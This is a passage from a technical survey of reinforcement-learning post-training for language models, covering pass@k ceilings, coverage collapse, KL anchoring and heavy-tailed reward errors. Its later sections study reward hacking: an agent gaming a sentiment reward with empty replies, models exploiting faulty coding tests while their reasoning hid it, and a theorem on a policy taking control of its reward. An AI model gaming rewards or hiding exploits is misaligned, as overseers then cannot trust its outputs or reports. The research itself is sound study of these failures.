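| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

At 150 steps, the change in pass@256, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts, was too small to support a conclusion. By 450 steps, the model solved about 43 fewer of the 821 Omni-MATH test problems by this measure. After short training, PPO and four other policy-gradient methods gave similar results to GRPO. Given many attempts at the 30 AIME 2024 problems, a separately trained Qwen2.5-7B solved 19, and the base model solved the same 19 plus four more. A reading of the base model's correct answers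 to the 25 hardest GSM8K problems it had solved found at least one sound solution for 24 of them, so the model wasn't merely guessing.

With right-or-wrong rewards, the optimal policy solves every problem at least as often as the base model does, so the fall in pass@256 must come from the training process. Without a KL penalty (β = 0), the objective makes no reference to the base model, which *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) links to catastrophic forgetting. Yet when Yue and colleagues added a KL penalty with β = 0.001, pass@1 stayed about the same and pass@128 was much lower. Tomihari (2026) suggests another cause in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*. A model's internal features for different texts often point in similar directions, so rewarding a token in one text also tends to make it more likely in others, and outputs become less varied.

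Pass@256 is an imperfect test of whether training created new abilities. If the base model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, it has only a 2.5% chance of solving it within 256 attempts, so training that raised the success rate on that problem to 69% would seem to have created an ability. The base model would produce any text given enough attempts, so an ability can only be new relative to some number of attempts.

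### Replies based on rewards and states

*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) tested whether concentrating probability on what the base model already prefers is enough. It used the same training procedure with two rewards, either correctness or the response's log-probability under the base model. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct reached 66.9% on MATH500 with the correctness reward. With the log-probability reward, it peaked at 63.5% and then fell to 19.6%, largely because that reward favours short answers. The correctness reward also did best on harder competition problems with Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

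This shows that the reward adds information. Sharpening by likelihood makes a 1-in-10,000 answer even rarer, whereas a correctness reward can make it common if the model samples it during training. This doesn't contradict Yue and colleagues, because the base model could already produce the answer.

*Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (Yuan and Xie, 2026) attributes the ceiling to how the state is defined. When the state is the full text, two attempts that reach the same position by different routes are in different states. Yuan and Xie replace the history with a compact description of the current position, such as the layout of a puzzle board.

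The first experiment used deep Q-learning to train two small networks on a ten-step combination lock, where any wrong choice sends the agent back to the start. The network that saw its current position learned the combination within 30,000 steps, while the one that saw its past actions still failed after 800,000. The second experiment trained Qwen3-4B on three kinds of puzzle, using the same reinforcement learning algorithm for both versions.

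| State given to the model | Sudoku | Sokoban | Futoshiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| History of actions | 92.3 | 2.5 | 0.2 |
| Current position | 97.1 | 76.1 | 75.0 |

The gains on Sokoban and Futoshiki are far too large to be due to chance. They are consistent with the limit Foster and colleagues proved, because the compact state changes the problem the model has to solve. Puzzles have an obvious compact state. For programming, Yuan and Xie suggest a snapshot of the code, and for mathematics, a list of established results. It is harder to say what a compact state for a half-written essay could leave out.

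### Coverage collapse and reference resets

Good coverage at the start of training may not last. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 10%, a decent response has a reward of 0.9 and a probability of 50%, and 100 responses with reward 0 share the remaining 40%. A policy-gradient step changes each response's logit in proportion to its probability times its advantage. This product is 0.045 for the best response and 0.175 for the decent one. After one step with a learning rate of 1, the average reward rises from 0.55 to 0.58, but the probability of the best response falls to 9.5%. A KL penalty has no effect on this step because the policy still equals the reference.

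Huang and colleagues use the term "coverage collapse" for the extreme form of this. They construct a case with a single prompt where the base model gives the best response at least one time in six. Plain policy-gradient training still makes that response exponentially rare while the average reward keeps rising, and then needs exponentially many steps to recover. This happens even with exact gradients, so noisy sampling isn't the cause. A penalty for moving away from the base model doesn't prevent the collapse, because the penalty has to be weak to allow a nearly optimal policy, and a weak penalty pulls the policy back only after the best response has become very rare.

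Their remedy is to reset the reference to the latest policy after each round of training. Each round can then use a large β to keep its changes small, and these changes add up. If every round reaches its exact optimum, the policy after t rounds is proportional to π_base exp(tR/β), the same as one round with β/t. The table applies this to the 1-in-10,000 example with β = 1.

| Rounds completed | Success rate | Attempts per success |
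|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 10,000 |
| 1 | 0.027% | 3,679 |
| 3 | 0.20% | 499 |
| 5 | 1.5% | 68 |
| 10 | 69% | 1.5 |

Ten rounds with a strong penalty reach the same policy as a single round at β = 0.1. The first round still needs 10,000 attempts for each success, so resets help keep coverage the base model already has but can't add coverage it lacks.

In practice, each round only approximates the optimum. Huang and colleagues prove that if the errors are small enough, every policy along the way gives the best responses at least half their original probability on most prompts (at least 72% of them for ten rounds). A version of PPO with resets then needs a number of steps proportional to C_base/ε³, where ε is the permitted shortfall in reward. This guarantee covers only models with frozen features and treats each response as a single choice.

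The theory also applies to methods that fit log-ratios to rewards. The training of Kimi K1.5 and K2 minimises nearly the same squared residual as TBRM, but with the latest policy as the reference. Huang and colleagues warn that online DPO with a fixed reference can collapse. KLQ and Advantage Matching probably can too, since their gradients on fresh samples match the policy gradient.

*Scaling Up RL* (2025) provides practical evidence for resets. During a long training run, scores on Codeforces programming problems suddenly dropped, and in other cases progress stalled while the KL divergence jumped. Resetting the reference model restored stable training. Each reset also reinitialised the optimiser's internal state, so the new reference alone may not explain the improvement.

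### What solutions from elsewhere change

A model trained on solutions written by people or a stronger model doesn't first have to produce a good answer by chance. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 had a higher pass@k than its base model at every k, while their models trained with reinforcement learning did not.

A few solutions from a teacher may be enough to help a model that rarely produces good answers. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) sampled 256 answers to each training problem and picked 20 problems that the model rarely solved or narrowly failed to solve. They fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to those 20 and then ran GRPO, repeating the cycle three times. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, average pass@256 rose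 by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, whereas GRPO alone lowered it by 0.5 points. On MATH500, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 73.6% to 88.0% with the teacher's solutions but fell to 55.4% with GRPO alone.

Cai and colleagues also report that 226 of the 538 problems the base models had failed became solvable, while 38 others stopped being solvable. These counts are less certain than the averages. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the count includes 86 problems unsolved at the start, but the benchmark scores imply 53. The base models would also have solved some of the failed problems with a second set of samples, because a problem with a success rate of 1 in 256 goes unsolved in 256 samples 37% of the time.

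Adding solutions from other sources to the dataset doesn't change the optimal policy under the KL-regularised objective. Suppose the base model has a one-in-a-billion chance of using one kind of solution, and β is 0.1. If all its other answers fail, the optimal policy uses that solution about once in 45,000 attempts, however many examples the dataset contains. The losses used by DQO, OREO, ShiQ and TBRM impose the same limit. If the reward exceeds the prompt's value by 0.9, the loss is lowest when the solution is about 8,100 times as likely as under the base model. Training lowers the solution's probability if it rises above that level, whereas supervised fine-tuning has no such limit.

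A solution with prior probability p and a reward advantage of 1 reaches even odds when the penalty weight β is about 1/log(1/p), which is 0.109 for a prior probability of one in 10,000 and 0.048 for one in a billion. At the β of 0.002 that TBRM used in mathematics, the penalty hardly matters at the optimum, but at the larger values common in chat training, it can cancel most of the benefit of outside data. Some methods have further limits. B-Coder's conservative target values each token by how the base model would continue, and methods that rely on a frozen proposer can't use an action it never proposes.

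The simplest way round the penalty is to fine-tune on the outside solutions first and use the result as the new reference. A developer can also weaken the penalty only where the base model struggles. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, show that training for pass@k with a KL penalty has the same optimum as ordinary training with a different β for each prompt:

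β_eff = β/[k(1 − p\*)^(k−1)]

where p\* is the success rate of the optimal policy. The divisor is the rate at which pass@k grows as the success rate rises, which is close to k on hard problems and close to zero on easy ones. With β = 0.2 and k = 8, the optimal success rates are as follows.

| Base model's success rate | Optimum of ordinary training | Optimum of pass@8 training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.5% | 21% |
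| 50% | 99.3% | 54% |

Performance on the hard problem improves a lot, but the single-attempt success rate on the easy one is much lower than it would otherwise be. This tradeoff makes sense only if the system gets several attempts at each problem.

Matrenok and colleagues estimate the base model's success rate on each prompt from a fixed set of samples drawn before training. This works poorly for the rarest answers. If the base model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a set of 64 samples will contain no correct answer 99.4% of the time. Even with the right β, training on the model's own samples would still require one of them to contain the answer.

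## How far the base model can be trusted as an anchor

Reward models score some outputs higher than they deserve, and training favours these outputs as much as those that earn their high scores. The usual safeguard is a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving far from the base model. Because reward models are most accurate on text similar to their training data, staying close to the base model should give the policy fewer errors to exploit.

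Limiting the KL divergence from the base model limits how common a rare behaviour can become. If the base model does something in one response in a million, a policy that always does it has a divergence of at least 13.8 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms) over a whole response. But a divergence of 1 nat allows the behaviour in about 9.5% of responses, and 10 nats allows it in about 76%. The protection this gives depends on the size of the divergence, which errors the reward model makes, and whether the base model's own behaviour is acceptable.

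### Bad habits in the prior

The base model learned to imitate internet text, including text that nobody would want an assistant to produce. Korbak's examples are insults and threats, private information copied from the training data, and common falsehoods. The KL penalty preserves these tendencies along with the good ones, because the optimal policy only reweights the base model's probabilities.

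Suppose a harmful continuation has a prior probability of 0.01 and every other continuation has zero reward. The table gives the harmful continuation's probability under the optimal policy.

| Reward for the harmful continuation | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 (the reward model recognises the harm) | 0.0002 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 0 (it misses the harm) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| +1 (it mistakes the harm for quality) | 0.07 | 0.996 |

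Suppose the base model produces a harmful continuation in 1% of responses. With a KL weight of β = 0.5, a reward penalty of 2 multiplies that probability by e⁻⁴, or 0.018, so the continuation still appears about once in 5,400 responses. A smaller β nearly eliminates it, but also makes the policy much more sensitive to rewards that are too high by mistake. If the reward model does not penalize the harm, no value of β helps. *GARDO* (2025) points out, for image generators, that when the reference model gives two outputs the same probability, the reward alone determines which one is favored, even if it ranks them wrongly.

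Another option is to improve the prior. Korbak trained models from the start to imitate text conditional on a score for how acceptable it was. His thesis reports that using human feedback during pretraining often works better than using it only in fine-tuning.

### Large reward errors at little KL cost

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a policy can exploit reward errors even when its KL divergence from the base model is small. The paper treats the measured reward as true utility plus an error. The result depends on whether the measured reward is heavy-tailed under the base model, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential.

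The construction takes all outputs with a reward above a threshold t and raises their total probability to c/t, for a constant c. These outputs contribute at least c to the average reward, however high t is. The KL divergence from the base model is roughly c/t times the logarithm of the factor by which these outputs' probability rose. If the reward has a heavy tail under the base model, this logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as t rises.

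The table shows the cost for c = 10. The base model exceeds a reward of t with probability t⁻³ in the heavy-tailed case and e⁻ᵗ in the light-tailed case. The average reward rises by about 15 in the first case and 10 in the second.

| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding it | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 10.0 |
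| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

If true utility is light-tailed, a policy whose KL divergence from the base model is close to zero must have nearly the same average utility. If the measured reward is heavy-tailed, it can then rise without limit while the responses get no better. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The formula V = β log E[exp(R/β)], which value-based methods rely on, also fails because a heavy tail makes the expectation infinite for every β.

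The outcome is much better if the error and the utility are both light-tailed and independent. The factor exp(R/β) then splits into one factor for the error and one for utility, so the optimal policy weights useful outputs as strongly as it would with a perfect reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that if utility has no upper limit, its average grows without limit as β approaches zero.

Kwa and colleagues doubt that independence, a strong assumption, holds in practice. They give an example in which utility follows a standard normal distribution and the reward has errors only when utility is between −1 and 1. Selecting for ever higher reward then yields mediocre outputs with large errors. They put the limit of average utility at zero, though it appears to be 1, because outputs at the top of the range need slightly smaller errors to reach the same reward, but utility stops improving in either case.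 They suggest that such dependence explains why earlier studies found over-optimisation with reward models that seem to be light-tailed.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B. Starling's rewards on 16,000 texts from Llama 2 7B-chat looked approximately normally distributed, with no sign of a heavy tail. They also searched for token sequences that would get excessively high rewards from Starling. Using the best one in 1% of responses would increase the KL divergence from the base model by 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

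These tests can't rule out rare extremes, since 16,000 samples are too few to reveal much about outputs with a probability of one in a trillion. But ordinary training is also very unlikely to sample such outputs, for the same reason it misses rare good answers. Kwa and colleagues also point out that their low-KL policies are only one family of high-scoring policies, and training may well find others.

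Bounded rewards rule out this failure. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the average reward can rise by at most the square root of half the KL divergence, which is 0.1 for a divergence of 0.02. The pass-or-fail tests common in mathematics and code meet this condition. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) bounds a learned reward by using the predicted probability that a response would beat a reference response. However, Kwa and colleagues warn that bounding the reward can itself cause errors when the true stakes are extreme, as they can be for a system that trades shares.

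Developers could also replace the KL divergence. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) cites a proof that the chi-squared divergence gives guarantees that KL can't. The chi-squared divergence squares the probability ratio, so it heavily penalises making very rare outputs more common. In the heavy-tailed example, it rises from about 10,000 at the first threshold to 100 million at the third, while the KL divergence falls. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that Rényi divergences of order above one, which also penalise large ratios heavily, prevent unlimited reward inflation for some heavy-tailed rewards. The theorem doesn't cover power laws such as the t⁻³ tail above.

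### What an imitator can't rule out

Even a base model trained only on the words of careful people would be an imperfect anchor. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that training an imitator makes the person's divergence from the model small. Safety requires the new policy's divergence from the person to be small, which this training doesn't guarantee. If a person never takes some action and the model gives it a probability of 1%, the person's divergence from the model is only 0.01. A policy that copies the model exactly incurs no KL penalty, yet its divergence from the person is infinite.

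Their main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that considers every computable explanation of the person's behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. The argument has four steps:

1. For any explanation of the person's behaviour, there is a second program that makes the same predictions until some event occurs, and then predicts actions that earn nearly the maximum reward.
2. If this second program is Δ bits longer, its prior weight is 2^−Δ times that of the first.
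3. As long as the event hasn't happened, both programs fit the data equally well, so more data doesn't change their relative weights.
4. A policy can wait for the event and then follow the second program. The total KL cost is at most about Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats, however long the policy continues.

If Δ is 100 bits, the policy's total KL divergence from the base model is at most about 69 nats, which averages 0.00007 nats per token over a million tokens. Extra training data helps only by making simple unprecedented events rarer, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly.

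The theorem implies a safety problem if near-maximal reward requires harmful behaviour, such as taking control of the reward, and the system is capable enough to work this out. However, the idealised imitator is impossible to compute, and real language models may favour simple explanations less strongly than it does, or generalise to new situations in ways the theorem doesn't describe.

Cohen and colleagues looked for the effect in practice by training an agent to play a teacher in a text conversation. Mixtral-8x7B played the student and also served as the reference policy. The agent's reward was the positive sentiment of the student's replies, scored from 0 to 1. When the team used a fixed KL coefficient, the agent either found a high-scoring strategy whose reward outweighed the penalty or never learned at all. They therefore built a policy whose total KL divergence from the reference policy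 could not exceed 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

The agent learned to send empty replies. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and when both sides stayed silent, many such replies fit within the 256-token limit. The agent used most of its KL budget at the start, after which the base model, Mixtral, predicted that the silence would continue. GPT-3.5 preferred the base model's conversations in 85% of comparisons with the agent given a 10-nat budget and 89% with the agent given 20 nats. In longer conversations with the same total budget, empty replies were at least as frequent, although the average KL divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should monitor the total divergence rather than the average per token.

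If a policy always behaves in some way and its KL divergence from the base model is 10 nats, the base model must behave that way in at least about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that real teachers are silent that often. But the base model, Mixtral, learned from web text, which may well contain broken transcripts with empty turns, and nobody checked how common they are. The experiment also doesn't test the claim that reward-maximising behaviour tends to be simple, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to reward.

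One proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which keeps several plausible models of the person being imitated and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose one model gives two actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives each 0.5. The imitator uses 0.5 and 0.3, and asks a person for help with the remaining probability of 0.2. If the correct model is in the set, a policy that stays within a given KL limit of the imitator also stays within that limit of the person. But there is no practical way to compute the imitator, and strict imitation could rule out useful actions that a person would never think of.

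One reader of Cohen and colleagues' forum post presenting the paper objected that people can often judge results far beyond their own abilities. For example, a cure for malaria would deserve a high reward even if some of the steps towards it looked strange. Another reader compared the silent teacher to an adversarial image, which has been changed slightly so that a classifier gets it badly wrong.

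### Evidence from recent training

Several experiments suggest that the KL penalty helps with ordinary reward errors. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that when PPO used an ordinary reward model, it produced much better policies with the penalty than without it. The penalty was unnecessary when the reward model had been trained to avoid overrating unfamiliar responses. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* derives limits on how far KL-constrained training can weaken a model's safety behaviour. In its experiments, training on tasks whose answers can be checked automatically improved reasoning while maintaining or improving safety on five adversarial benchmarks.

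Penalising a policy's divergence from the reference model doesn't correct the reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) objects that the penalty only restricts the search, and the policy still maximises the wrong objective. *ARMOR* (2026) adds that the usual direction of the divergence doesn't penalise a policy for abandoning most of what the reference model can do, so training can collapse onto a shortcut the reference model already uses. In its experiments, training eventually became unstable even with a penalty coefficient of β = 0.1.

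A policy can also write natural text while pursuing a bad plan. The UK AI Security Institute's *Preliminary investigation* (2026) reported that models learned to exploit faulty coding tests despite a KL penalty, and that the penalty made their written reasoning less likely to mention the exploits.

Many developers now rely less on the base model as an anchor. Lambert's *Lecture 10* reports that recent training recipes for agents, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, omit the penalty for moving away from a reference model and instead try to keep the policy close to the version that generated the training samples. Lambert considers this reasonable partly because automatic checks are much harder to over-optimise than reward models. But an anchor that moves with the policy doesn't limit how far the policy can eventually move from the base model. In the earlier table, a mistaken bonus of 1 raises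 the probability of the harmful continuation from 1% to 7% at β = 0.5. If the developer resets the reference after each round and the error persists, the probability reaches 97% after four rounds.

Resets may also help training avoid such errors. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that resets led to policies on which the reward model was more accurate. The paper's own method, which favours solutions where small changes to the weights have less effect, worked better than a KL penalty across several tasks.

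### Errors in a learned Q-function

Most value-based methods use the base model as an anchor, as PPO and DPO do, so they inherit the same undesirable behaviors from it and are just as vulnerable to reward errors. A learned Q-function adds another source of error, because it can be wrong even when the reward is right.

The danger is clearest when a system uses Q directly to choose tokens. Suppose a token has a prior probability of 1% and Q overrates it by one point. At β = 0.1, the system chooses that token 99.6% of the time, just as it would with the mistaken bonus. Considering more candidates makes the system more likely to choose an overrated one. If all candidates are equally good and the estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest estimate is too high by about 0.19 on average with 20 candidates and 0.44 with 100,000. Scoring only the base model's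 most likely tokens, as Q♯ does, limits this risk.

Bellman targets can also carry errors back to earlier tokens. With the same errors spread over many tokens, a soft value at β = 0.1 is about 0.05 too high, and each earlier position can add a similar amount. The bias should be smaller in practice because the base model usually puts most of its probability on a few tokens. Methods that train on final rewards, such as Q♯, avoid this accumulation. PPO's critic also makes errors, but PPO doesn't search for tokens that the critic overrates, and it keeps scoring new responses with the actual reward.

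The direct evidence comes mostly from old dialogue systems. *Human-centric Dialog Training via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) found, as the 2019 chatbot study had, that a KL penalty kept Q-learning from drifting into unrealistic language. *CHAI* (2022) drew its candidate replies from a language model to guard against choosing ones whose value was overestimated.

There appears to be no direct evidence on whether modern value-based methods are more or less exploitable than DPO or PPO. A fair test would use the same base model and faulty feedback for all three, then compare true quality at equal KL divergence from the base model. It would also need a version with an accurate reward, to separate errors in Q from errors in the reward model. No one seems to have measured whether errors in learned Q-functions are heavy-tailed, either. If they are, a value-guided policy could reach very high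 predicted values with little KL divergence from the base model, even with a bounded reward, unless the developer limits the Q-values to the possible range of rewards.
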